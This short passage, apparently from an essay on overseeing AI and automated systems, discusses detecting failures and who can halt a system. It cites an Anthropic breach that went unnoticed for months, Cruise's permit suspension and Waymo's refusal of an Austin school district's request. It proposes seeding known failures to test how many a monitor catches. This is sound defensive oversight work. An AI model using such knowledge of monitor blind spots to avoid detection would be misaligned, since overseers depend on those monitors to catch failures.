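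Detection is often the hardest condition to meet. One of Anthropic's four break-ins went unnoticed for about seven months, although the company had the records all along. Users may not report a subtle mistake in medical advice because they don't recognize it. Before widening access, a developer could plant known failures among ordinary records and measure how many its monitors catch. If the monitors miss half, a month without alerts is weak evidence that nothing happened. Reports from outsiders also help, and the UN's reporting duties for automated vehicles should give regulators more of them.

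The power to halt a system has to belong to someone who sees the evidence and doesn't lose money by acting on it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash. In Austin, the school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo refused, and the district had no authority to force it to comply.
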